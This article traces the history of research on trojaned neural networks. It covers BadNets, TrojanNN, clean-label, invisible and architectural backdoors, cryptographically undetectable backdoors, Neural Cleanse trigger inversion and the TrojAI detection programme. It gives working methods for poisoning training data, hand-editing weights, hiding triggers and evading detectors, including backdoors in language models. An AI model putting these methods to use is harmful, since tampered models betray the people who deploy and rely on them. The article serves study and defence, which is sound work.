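# BadNets and the origins of research on trojaned neural networks

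## BadNets: planting a hidden trigger through poisoned training data

A trojan, also called a backdoor, is behaviour that an attacker hides in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or feature the attacker chose in advance. For example, a face-recognition system might work as its user expects but admit any stranger who wears a certain pair of glasses. Research on trojans began to grow rapidly in 2017, when groups at New York University and Purdue University each published a way of building such a network. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the New York group's paper, used data poisoning, which means adding doctored examples to the data from which the network learns.

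### Classifiers, and two ways to fool them

Most of the early work concerned classifiers. A classifier takes an input such as a photograph, scores each label on a fixed list, and returns the label with the highest score. The scores depend on a very large number of parameters, or weights. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to bring the network's answers on a set of labelled examples closer to the labels. The developer then measures accuracy on a validation set, which contains labelled examples not used in training.

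Training a large network from scratch is expensive, so many developers use transfer learning. They take a network someone else trained, keep the early layers, which detect generally useful features such as edges, and retrain only the last few layers for the new task.

Trojans are easy to confuse with adversarial examples because both make a classifier err on an altered input. In an adversarial example, the attacker leaves the network unchanged and searches for a small change to the input that produces a wrong label. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models. The maker of a trojan alters the network itself and can therefore pick almost any trigger. Evtimov and colleagues had recently caused an unaltered sign classifier to misread a stop sign by putting stickers on it, but they had to compute a pattern that would work, whereas a trojaned classifier can respond to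 a plain yellow square.

Gu and colleagues also expected trojans to remain a problem even if adversarial examples were solved, because neural networks are built to detect properties of inputs and treat inputs with those properties differently. This seems right, since a defence that makes a network ignore tiny perturbations need not make it ignore a visible sticker that the training data consistently tie to one label.

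### What the attacker controls and what the user can check

BadNets describes two ways a user might end up with a trojaned network. In the first, the user outsources training by sending a training set and a description of the network's architecture (the number, size and type of its layers) to a company with enough computing power, which sends back the weights. In the second, the user downloads a pre-trained model from a public repository and adapts it by transfer learning.

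A dishonest trainer has a nearly free hand. He may add examples to the training data, change the settings of the learning algorithm, or even set weights directly. He may not change the architecture, because the user specified it, and he never sees the user's validation set. Gu and colleagues then give him two conditions to meet. The user accepts the network only if its accuracy on the validation set reaches some threshold $a^*$, which might come from a service contract or from a simpler model that the user trained in-house. So the trojaned network $F_{adv}$ must satisfy

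$$\text{accuracy}(F_{adv}, D_{valid}) \ge a^*.$$

For the other condition, let $P(x) = 1$ if the input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Whenever $P(x) = 1$, the trojaned network must return the attacker's label $l(x)$, which must differ from the label an honestly trained network would give. In a targeted attack, $l(x)$ is a specific target label chosen by the attacker, while in an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. For the download route, both conditions apply to the retrained network on the user's new task.

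Validation cannot expose a network like this. The validation set contains only clean images, so the accuracy score doesn't measure how the network handles images with the trigger. A trojaned network that agreed with an honestly trained one on every clean image would get the same score, however badly it behaved on other images. A larger validation set would help only if some of the new images happened to contain the trigger, and the user doesn't know what to look for.

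An attacker who could choose the architecture could run a second network alongside the first to detect the trigger, and add a small third network to override the answer when the trigger appears. But the user fixes the architecture, so the attacker needs weights that make a single network do all three jobs. Gu and colleagues found that ordinary training on poisoned data produces such weights.

### Handwritten digits

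BadNets first tested its attack on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A network of a common design, with two convolutional layers (which slide small filters across the image) and two fully connected ones, classified 99.5% of the digits correctly when trained on clean data. The trigger was either a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner or a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. This corner is always dark in the original images, so no clean digit could set off the trojan by accident.

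The attacker copies a random share of the training images, stamps the trigger onto each copy, and gives the copy whatever label he wants the network to return. He adds the copies to the training set, keeping the originals unchanged, and trains the network. Suppose the set contains the same handwritten 3 twice, once plain with the label 3 and once with the bright-pixel trigger and the label 8. To fit both, the network must use the pixel to tell them apart. BadNets reports that some runs required a change to the step size or batch size before the training error would settle, which the threat model allows.

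In the single-target version, the attacker wants the network to label triggered images of one digit as one other digit. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ordered pairs of digits with the one-pixel trigger. They measured error on triggered images against the attacker's label, so a low error means a successful attack. The highest error was 0.09%, for 1s labeled as 5s. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label, was therefore at least 99.91% for every pair. Clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free images that the network labels correctly, barely changed. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the honestly trained network, and in some cases slightly below it.

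The all-to-all version is more demanding because the network must recognise a triggered digit and then label it as the next digit up. The backdoored network's average error was 0.56% on triggered images and 0.48% on clean images, compared with 0.50% on clean images for a network trained without poisoned data.

A few filters in the network's first layer appeared to respond only to the trigger, which suggests that training had built a small trigger detector inside the existing architecture. Adding more triggered images to the training set made the trojan more reliable but lowered accuracy on clean images. The attack still succeeded when triggered images made up 10% of the set. An outsider would struggle to slip in that many, though a trainer who controls the whole dataset could add them easily.

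### Stop signs

A trojaned digit reader poses little danger, so Gu and colleagues moved on to the sort of system a self-driving car might use. They chose Faster R-CNN, a network that locates objects in a photograph and then classifies them. They used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were three stickers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. Gu and colleagues pasted the stickers digitally onto signs in the training images, scaled them to the size of each sign, and relabelled the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They could not tilt the stickers to match the angle of each sign, because the dataset did not record it.

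The results, in per cent, were these:

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs, correct | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed-limit signs, correct | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs, correct | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average on clean signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Stickered stop signs read as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

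With each of the three trojans, the network misclassified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues correctly describe its average accuracy on clean images as comparable to that of the honestly trained network, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell with every sticker. With the bomb sticker, it fell by 12 points, from 88.3% to 76.3%. (A plain mean of the three classes for the bomb network would be 85.4%, not 87.1%, so the published average presumably gives more weight to classes with more images.) A user who set a threshold for each class and had an honestly trained network for comparison would have had good reason to reject the bomb network. The claim that validation cannot reveal a trojan therefore holds for an ideal trojan but not for this one.

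BadNets also describes an untargeted version of the attack, in which the yellow square should produce any wrong label. The network trained this way correctly classified 86.4% of clean signs but only 1.3% of stickered signs. The honest network correctly classified 82.0% of stickered signs.

The researchers also tested the trigger on a real stop sign near their office by sticking a yellow Post-it note on it and photographing it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. BadNets reports this test on only one sign, with no trials across distances, angles or weather. Still, the result shows that a trojan trained on digitally pasted squares can respond to a physical one.

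BadNets found no first-layer filters devoted to the trigger in the sign networks. The paper speculates that stickers appear at so many sizes and angles that the network has to build its detector over several layers. But the last convolutional layer had three groups of neurons that were active when the sticker was present and inactive otherwise.

### From American signs to Swedish ones

Those neurons make downloading a trained network dangerous because transfer learning commonly leaves the convolutional layers unchanged. In the experiment, a user downloads the trojaned US network and retrains its three fully connected layers from scratch on clean images of Swedish signs, which come in five classes. Retraining removes the link between the sticker and any particular label, but the trigger neurons remain. When a sticker appears, they send the new layers a signal that those layers were not trained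 to handle. The attacker can therefore still cause mistakes but can no longer choose which wrong answer the network gives.

On Swedish signs without the trigger, the network derived from the trojaned model was 74.9% accurate, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network derived from an untampered model. On signs with the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, 8.6 points below the other network's 70.2% on the same images.

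The BadNets abstract gives a much larger figure, a drop of 25%, which matches a strengthened version of the attack. In this version, the attacker multiplies the incoming weights of the trigger neurons by a factor $k$ before uploading the US model, so that these neurons fire more strongly. With $k = 20$, accuracy on triggered Swedish signs fell to 45.1%, 25.1 points below the honest network's 70.2%. Clean accuracy also fell, to 68.3%, or 4.4 points below the honest network (the paper gives this drop as 3%). At $k = 100$, accuracy was 30.8% on triggered signs and 59.4% on clean ones. The amplified results show what an attacker can achieve by planning for the retraining, but the unamplified result better measures how much of a trojan survives it without amplification.

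### The model supply chain

These attacks would matter little if few people used downloaded models, so Gu and colleagues examined how people obtained them. They chose the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pre-trained networks, with 39 models. They called the route from a model's maker to its user the model supply chain, by analogy with physical goods.

A typical entry in the Zoo was a short page with a link to the weights, usually stored on another server, and a hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. Caffe's download script checked the hash. But an attacker could edit the Zoo's wiki page to add a trojaned model, or redirect an existing link to a different page with a valid hash for the trojaned file. An attacker could also break into the server that held the weights, or swap the file in transit if the connection was unencrypted. In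 those last two cases the hash would no longer match, but users might not notice.

The audit of the Caffe Model Zoo suggested that users were unlikely to notice a tampered model. Twenty-two entries listed no hash. The hash listed for one well-known model, Network in Network, did not match the file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues found no sign of tampering and supposed that the model's owner had updated the weights and forgotten to update the hash. Conversion scripts could also carry a Caffe model into TensorFlow, Keras and several other frameworks, so a trojan in the Zoo could have spread well beyond Caffe's users. Gu and colleagues recommended that people get models only from trusted sources over secure channels, and that repositories require digital signatures.

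Publishers have since begun signing models. According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 is signed. A signature proves only who released a model and that nobody has altered it since, so a publisher can still sign a trojaned model. Checking lags behind signing, and Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, reports that verification is still manual when a server downloads a model. Many people also run compressed copies of language models instead of the signed originals. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) found that none of 198 popular repositories of such copies recorded everything an outsider would need to rebuild a copy and compare the two.

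### Who was first

Accounts differ on who discovered neural trojans, partly because several groups had the idea within months of each other and partly because some of the researchers share a surname. *A Survey on Neural Trojans*, by Liu, Mondal and colleagues, credits the discovery to "Liu et al." in 2017. The name fits two papers from that year, one from Purdue and one from the University of Maryland, where the survey's authors work.

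Geigel's *Neural network Trojan* (2013) was the first of these papers to describe a network with a hidden function that a chosen input activates. Geigel hid a malicious program in the network's weights, and a specific input caused the system to interpret data as that program. The attack required modified code as well as a compromised dataset. In BadNets, the backdoor is entirely in the classifier's weights, with no malware or altered software.

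Gu and colleagues posted *BadNets* in August 2017, and a journal version by Gu, Liu and colleagues (2019) followed in *IEEE Access*. *BadNets* was the first to show that poisoned training could make a standard architecture err on inputs containing a trigger without spoiling its validation score, and that the damage could survive transfer learning. The Purdue report, *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2017), carries a year but no month, so dates alone cannot settle which came first. Neither cites the other, and they look like independent work. The Purdue group was the first to trojan a finished model that someone else had trained, without its original training data, by deriving the trigger from the network itself.

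*Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017), the Maryland paper, appeared in October 2017. Its setting resembles outsourced training, except that the victim buys a ready-made network from a vendor, as chip designers buy circuit blocks. The trigger was a whole class of unfamiliar images rather than a stamp on an ordinary one. These images showed the digit 4 in printed computer fonts and were given to a network meant to read handwriting. When the training data included 864 of them alongside 60,000 normal images, 99.2% of the printed 4s in the test activated the trojan, and average clean accuracy fell only from 97.97% to 97.77%.

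The paper's main novelty was its defences, since it was the first of the group to build and measure several. Decision trees that screened out unfamiliar inputs caught 99.8% of the triggers but also rejected 12.2% of legitimate digits. Further training on 12,000 clean examples cut the trojan's response rate to 5.9% but lowered clean accuracy by about two points. A preprocessing network that redrew each image before it reached the classifier disabled 90.2% of the triggers. All the tests used MNIST and one kind of trigger, which looked quite unlike the normal data and was therefore the easiest case for a filter of unfamiliar inputs.

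Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) followed in December with *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. They presented backdoor attacks as a new type of attack, although by then only their attacker was new. He does not train the model, knows nothing of its architecture and sees none of the training data except the few examples he adds. Around 50 poisoned images in a face-recognition training set of about 600,000 gave an attack success rate above 90%. That is roughly one image in 12,000, compared with one in ten in the digit experiments in *BadNets*. Chen and colleagues pointed out that a single insider on a company's data-collection team could supply that many poisoned images.

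## TrojanNN and the attacks that followed

The attacker in BadNets trains the network himself, mislabels as many images as he likes, and uses a visible trigger. Later researchers found ways to do without each of these conditions.

### Attacking a finished network

People who publish a trained network often keep its training data private, so Liu and colleagues at Purdue designed an attack that needs only the downloaded network. It became known as TrojanNN.

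The attacker begins by computing a trigger. He picks a region of the image, such as a patch in the shape of a logo, and a neuron in one of the middle layers, preferably one with large incoming weights. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the pixels inside the region to minimise

$$\text{cost}(x) = (v - f(x))^2,$$

where $f(x)$ is the neuron's activation on input $x$ and $v$ is a high value that the attacker wants it to reach. In a face-recognition network, the finished patch raised one neuron's activation from 0 to 107.

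The attacker next creates images for retraining the network. For each label, he starts with an average of many public face photographs and adjusts it until the network assigns it that label with high confidence. The result seldom looks like the person the label refers to, but it can replace the missing training images.

The attacker then retrains only the layers after the chosen neuron, using each substitute image twice, once plain with its own label and once with the trigger and the target label. This strengthens the path from that neuron to the target label and weakens other paths to it, so that clean images of other people aren't given that label.

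An arbitrary trigger such as BadNets' yellow square worked poorly in this setting. An arbitrary logo activates many neurons slightly but none strongly, so the attacker has to increase many weights for the logo to determine the output. Those changes make the network less accurate on clean images, and the attacker lacks the data to correct this. When Liu and colleagues tried an arbitrary logo on the face network, even with part of the training data, they got only 65% accuracy on clean images and a 64% attack success rate.

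The full method did much better. The table gives percentage results for four of the five attacked networks. "Original" data came with the network, and "outside" data came from elsewhere.

| Network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success, original data | Attack success, outside data | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 78.0 | 75.4 | 95.5 | 100 | 87 |
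| Speech recognition | 99.0 | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 7 |
| Age recognition | 55.8 | 55.6 | 100 | 100 | 7 |
| Sentence sentiment | 79.0 | 75.5 | 90.8 | 88.6 | 2 |

The fifth network steered a car in a simulator. A particular roadside billboard made the car turn right and leave the track, but its steering error without the billboard stayed the same.

The paper's abstract gives the time needed as "minutes to hours", which is wrong for the largest network, the face network. Producing its substitute images alone took 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days, because the attacker needs one image for every label and the network had more than 2,600 labels. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues give the time as "several days" on a laptop without a graphics processor. That is still much less than the weeks or months the original training took.

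The trojan also partly survived transfer learning. Liu and colleagues retrained the last two layers of the trojaned age network to recognise gender. The retrained network was 76.2% accurate on normal images and 56.0% on triggered ones, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A network derived from the original, untrojaned one scored 76.7% and 74.8%.

### Poisoned images with correct labels

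If an attacker poisons data without controlling the training, someone could inspect the data and notice mislabelled images, such as a dog labelled "bird". Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed that finding such images takes little effort. They poisoned 100 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank the whole set by how badly each image fitted its label. The 300 worst included about 20 of the poisoned images, many of them plainly mislabelled.

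The attacker might respond by stamping the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. In this clean-label attack, every poisoned example carries a label that looks correct. The simple form of the attack fails because a network that can recognise a bird by its shape can classify the image without relying on the trigger. Even when Turner and colleagues stamped a quarter of the images in the target class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes.

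They solved this by making the birds harder to recognise. One version used a generative network to blend each image slightly towards another class. The other, which worked better, added a small adversarial perturbation computed on a separate network. A person still sees a bird, but the image's own features now mislead a classifier, so the trigger becomes the easiest clue to the label. With 75 such images (1.5% of the target class and 0.15% of the training set), the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half the classes, and accuracy on clean images did not visibly change.

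Turner and colleagues also tested their explanation of why the attack worked. When they removed the trigger from the poisoned images, the network's error on them stayed high throughout training, showing that it had learned to label those images by the trigger rather than the bird.

This attacker knows the victim's architecture and training method and has access to similar data. The attack was weaker but still worked when the attacker had to prepare the perturbations on a different architecture and dataset.

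*Poison Frogs!*, by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), also used correctly labelled poisoned examples, and histories of trojans often include it. Its poisoned examples make the trained network misclassify one test image that the attacker chose in advance, but they do not create a trigger that the attacker could add to other images.

Clean-label attacks have since moved from digital stamps to ordinary objects as triggers. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026) planted trojans that respond to real sunglasses or a real tennis ball, although no poisoned training image contains either. The attack perturbs a few images of the target class so that training on them changes the network in much the same way as training on mislabelled photographs of the object would. With 30 perturbed images, 0.29% of a face dataset, sunglasses caused the intended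 misidentification 99.1% of the time. The older method of Turner and colleagues succeeded 0.1% of the time in the same test. Its trigger is a fixed digital pattern, whereas a real object varies in angle, size and lighting.

Dao and colleagues tried 15 defences against their attack and most failed, so clean-label poisoning remains a threat, at least in this newer form. Two filters caught some of the poisoned images but often discarded many clean ones too. One method of repairing the trained network worked well.

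It still requires the attacker to know or guess the victim's architecture. Poison prepared on one common network succeeded 81.5% of the time against the same design but less than 3% of the time against three others. Preparing it on all four designs raised success to between 87% and 94% on three of them, but only to 37% on the fourth. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024), also found that unintended objects could set off the trojan, which might alert the owner.

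### Triggers that people cannot see

A bright square in the corner of an image can reveal the poisoning even if the label is correct, so Turner and colleagues tried a trigger that only slightly lightened or darkened the corner pixels. With this trigger, 75 poisoned images were too few, but about 300, or 6% of the class, were enough. The attacker can also train with the faint trigger and use a bold one after training. Wherever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, the bold one raised success to essentially 100%.

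Chen and colleagues introduced the idea of fading a trigger into the picture in 2017. They blended an image of sunglasses into training photographs, then fooled the face-recognition system with the real pair. Experiments by Dao and colleagues suggest that switching from a digital trigger to a physical one is unreliable. They pasted digital sunglasses onto mislabelled training photographs and tested the network with people wearing real ones. The attack succeeded 72.7% of the time if the victim retrained only the last layer, but 17.3% if the victim retrained the whole network.

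Other attacks add no recognisable pattern. WaNet, by Nguyen and Tran (2021), stretches and bends the entire image very slightly. During training, the network also sees images with other random distortions and their correct labels, so it learns to respond to one particular warp. Li and colleagues (2021) used sample-specific triggers. A second neural network hides a short message in each image as faint noise, and the noise differs from image to image, so a defender who compares triggered images finds no shared patch. Both papers reported attack success rates close to 100% on standard image datasets.

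A trigger can also lie in an image's low frequencies, the gradual changes of brightness across the whole picture. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes such triggers as almost imperceptible to people and difficult for defences that filter images.

An attacker can wear sunglasses as a trigger in front of a camera, but to use most invisible triggers, such as a warp, he has to alter the image file before it reaches the classifier. Invisible triggers are therefore better suited to attacking a service that accepts uploads than a self-driving car.

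### Changing the weights or the architecture

An attacker with access to the model can insert a backdoor without poisoned data. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin identified neurons in a trained network that they could repurpose without much harm to its normal performance, and changed the weights by hand.

In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues hid the trojan in the network's architecture rather than its weights. BadNets had ruled this out because the user specifies the architecture, but in practice many people copy the architecture along with someone else's code. The researchers added a connection that carries the raw image past the early layers to a later one. They placed a fixed detector on this connection that measures the white and the black in each small patch and multiplies the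 two. The product is large only where both are strong, as in a tiny checkerboard. When such a pattern appears, the detector's output overwhelms the signals from the rest of the network.

They compared the three kinds of trojan on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10% accuracy. For each kind, they trained 50 networks and kept the most effective one that was at least 75% accurate on clean images. They then used other image datasets to test whether the trojans survived further training.

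| Trojan | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger | After fine-tuning | After retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Poisoned data, as in BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% | Fades slowly | Gone |
| Hand-edited weights | 77.0% | 19.6% | Gone after one pass through the data | Gone |
| Architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% | Remains | Remains |

The architectural trojan survives retraining because its detector has no adjustable weights. In the hardest test, the researchers discarded every weight and retrained the network on photographs of 12 celebrities. When the checkerboard was in the corner of the photographs, the network identified every celebrity as Will Smith. The attacker did not choose that label. This design lets him cause errors but not pick a target label, because he cannot know what the later layers will learn.

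Editing weights by hand looks weak in this comparison, but the technique has improved. Reese and colleagues describe a method that edits a language model's weights using 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and its success rate is often near 100%.

Architectural trojans are still hard to remove, which is their main strength. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, concludes that cleaning the data, resetting the weights or fine-tuning is not enough by itself to remove them. It also describes a newer use of these trojans. Servers often process several users' requests in one batch, and a malicious architecture can leak or alter other users' results in that batch.

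The defence against such trojans is to inspect the model's architecture, where a connection that runs from the raw input almost to the output looks odd. Reese and colleagues argue that a buyer can fairly easily compare a model with the published architecture it is supposed to follow, and they left these trojans out of their programme for that reason. The argument is convincing for standard designs but less so for computer-generated architectures, which Bober-Irizar and colleagues note are already irregular and hard to check by eye.

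### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

An experiment can show that a trojan escapes the defences of its day, but a better defence may come along. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, looked for a mathematical guarantee. Their attacker is a dishonest trainer who delivers a classifier $\tilde h$ with two possible answers, $+1$ and $-1$, and keeps a secret key. With the key, he can turn any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ such that

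$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x).$$

A bank's loan classifier, for instance, might reject an applicant until he changes the last few digits of the amount he requests. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no algorithm running in feasible (polynomial) time can reliably distinguish the backdoored classifier $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained one.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved one result that applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The attacker adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature, and changes the answer when the signature is valid. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so nobody else can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, and seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't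 help. The attacker can also construct the network so that further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged. But the proof covers only users who query the model without looking inside, and someone who inspects the weights may find the signature checker.

A second theorem covers users who have the complete weights and the training data, but it applies to far fewer models. These are networks with one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random and then leaves fixed while he fits the output layer. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. He replaces ordinary random weights with ones that contain a faint periodic pattern along a secret direction $s$. To notice this, a detector would have to tell pairs $(y, z)$ that satisfy

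$$z = \gamma \langle y, s\rangle + e \pmod 1$$

from pairs in which $z$ is purely random. Here $y$ is a random vector, $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor and $e$ is a little noise. This task is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) on which cryptographers base codes meant to withstand quantum computers. The theorem assumes that those lattice problems are hard in the worst case. A variant for another type of one-layer network relies on the hardness of a different statistical problem, sparse principal component analysis.

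Goldwasser and colleagues proved less than their conclusion that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Their second theorem does not cover deep networks in which training adjusts every layer, which include all the networks attacked in the experiments above. They also did not show that the backdoor hidden in the random weights survives further training. That backdoor is easy to steal, because the attacker activates it by adding the key to the input, and anyone who sees the input before and after can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

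The theorems concern detection, and a user may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding random noise to each input and averaging the classifier's answers, which cancels the effect of small changes to the input if the user knows roughly how small they are. A client who can verify the training and supply the random numbers also prevents the second attack.

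Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that data poisoning cannot give an attacker the same cryptographic protection. If the secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, then training on those examples is a way of learning the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get a working copy of the rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's training also fails.

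Kaneko tested this on four language models with two kinds of secret rule. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. The proof covers attacks with false labels, such as BadNets, but not attacks in which the attacker tunes the poisoned images to the secret. It also assumes that the defender already has inputs with the trigger. Someone who has just downloaded a suspicious model usually has none and must first search the model for a trigger.

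## Finding and removing trojans: Neural Cleanse and the TrojAI program

The Purdue group behind TrojanNN suggested a check for a user who has a suspicious network but no example of the trigger. The user runs the network on clean images and counts the wrong answers for each label. A trojan strengthens the network's paths to the target label, so more of these mistakes may land on that label. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) found that this check consistently failed on a trojaned network for German traffic signs. Planting a trojan can change a network's mistakes on clean images in unexpected ways, and the target label may not receive more of them.

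Wang and colleagues tried to reconstruct the trigger from the network, an approach now called trigger inversion. The user needs the network, some correctly labelled clean images and a graphics processor, but no poisoned data.

### The smallest change that works on every image

For each label, Neural Cleanse finds the smallest change that makes the network assign that label to every image, then checks whether one of these changes is suspiciously small. For example, if a small yellow square makes a network label any sign a speed limit, the change needed for "speed limit" is no bigger than that square. For a label without a trigger, such as "yield", an attacker would normally have to alter much more of each image.

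A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern $\Delta$ gives a colour for every pixel, and the mask $m$ gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the pattern covers the original image. The altered image $x'$ is

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta,$$

calculated pixel by pixel. Because the mask can take values between 0 and 1, an optimiser can adjust it gradually. For each label $y_t$, the optimiser looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

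$$\ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over the clean images. Here $f$ is the network and $\ell$ is the classification loss, which is low when the network gives the altered images the label $y_t$. The size of the mask, $|m|$, is the sum of its values, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalises a large mask. The program adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes so that the trigger still works on more than 99% of the images.

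This gives one mask size per label, and the last step looks for an outlier. Take a network with ten labels and these invented mask sizes: 12, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 74, 78, 80 and 84. The median is 71. The distances from the median are 59, 11, 7, 5, 1, 1, 3, 7, 9 and 13, and their own median, the median absolute deviation, is 7. Neural Cleanse multiplies this by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The smallest mask then scores

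$$\frac{71-12}{1.4826 \times 7} \approx 5.7.$$

The threshold is 2, so the program flags that label as a likely target. The next smallest mask, 60, scores only 1.1. The program ignores unusually large masks because a trojan makes a label easier to reach.

### What the search found

Wang and colleagues tested six trojaned networks. They made four with the BadNets method, for handwritten digits, traffic signs and two sets of faces. The other two were face networks from the TrojanNN team. Neural Cleanse flagged all six, with scores above 3, and flagged none of their clean counterparts.

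Neural Cleanse was less reliable at identifying the target label. In a face network with 1,283 labels, it flagged the correct label and 23 others that had not been targeted. Wang and colleagues argue that these 23 labels are at least unusually vulnerable, and that repairing them reduces accuracy by less than one percentage point. But a list of 24 labels is less useful than a single label to a user who wants to know whether someone tampered with a model, and for what purpose.

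The search is also slow because it repeats the optimisation for every label. Scanning that face network took 5.2 hours. Dropping unpromising labels early cut this to 1.3 hours, but a full scan of the largest networks could take up to 17 days.

For the BadNets networks, the triggers that Neural Cleanse reconstructed appeared in the right place and looked roughly like the originals. For the two TrojanNN networks, they appeared elsewhere and were about 11 and 6 times smaller than the originals. Neural Cleanse finds the smallest pattern that sets off the trojan, which may not be the one the attacker chose.

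One way Wang and colleagues tried to repair the networks was pruning, which switches off the neurons that respond most strongly to the reconstructed trigger. In the traffic-sign network, switching off 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer brought the attack success rate close to zero and lowered clean accuracy by 5 points. Pruning an earlier layer worked better on all four BadNets networks, with accuracy losses below 0.8 points. But in one TrojanNN network, pruning 30% of neurons cut the success rate of the reconstructed trigger to 10.1% while the attacker's real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time, so a defender who tested only the reconstructed trigger would have thought the repair had mostly succeeded.

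The other repair, unlearning, briefly retrains the network on clean images, with the reconstructed trigger added to some of them and their correct labels kept. One pass through the data reduced the real trigger's success rate to 6.7% or less in all six networks, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. Retraining on clean images alone nearly disabled the TrojanNN trojans but left the BadNets triggers working more than 93% of the time, so repairing the BadNets networks required the reconstructed trigger.

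### Triggers that are not small

Neural Cleanse depends on the real trigger being much smaller than the change needed to make the network assign inputs to a label with no backdoor. Wang and colleagues tested this by enlarging the white square that served as the trigger in the traffic-sign network. Once the square exceeded 14 by 14 pixels in a 32-by-32 image, about a fifth of the picture, the mask for the backdoored label no longer stood out.

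A person can easily notice a large white square, but WaNet, sample-specific noise and low-frequency triggers add no small patch to find, and the images still look normal. A colour filter, such as a sepia tone, also changes every pixel.

An attacker can also make a trigger work only on images of one class, so that no small change works on images of every class. The defender then has to search every pair of original and target labels, which for 43 traffic signs means 1,806 searches instead of 43. Wang and colleagues detected a trojan of this kind in a digit network but left a full evaluation to later work.

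Other researchers have moved the search away from pixels. Reese and colleagues describe FeatureRE, which looks for a trigger's effect on the network's internal activations and detected trojans with 93% accuracy in tests that included WaNet. They also describe GRASP, a way to train a trojan so that such searches miss it.

### A competition with sealed models

The researchers who built these early defences mostly tested them on trojans they had planted or chosen themselves. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, set up a more independent test. IARPA's programme page, *TrojAI*, gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing but has a trojan that makes it classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. The agency wanted software that could find such a trojan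 in a finished model before anyone used the model.

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020. An extension in 2022 added more types of AI and work on removing trojans. The final report is dated 23 January 2026. Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International led the research teams, which also included universities such as Purdue.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests in rounds. For each round, its staff and their partners trained a batch of models, about half of them trojaned, and published some, labeled as trojaned or clean, so that teams could develop detectors. They kept the test models on NIST's machines. Teams submitted software, which ran there without an internet connection and gave each model a probability of being trojaned. Teams could not inspect the test models by hand, so their detectors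 had to work without human help. For most rounds, NIST also held back another set of models to check whether teams had tuned their software to the test set through repeated submissions. Outside groups could enter, and NIST posted the results on a public leaderboard.

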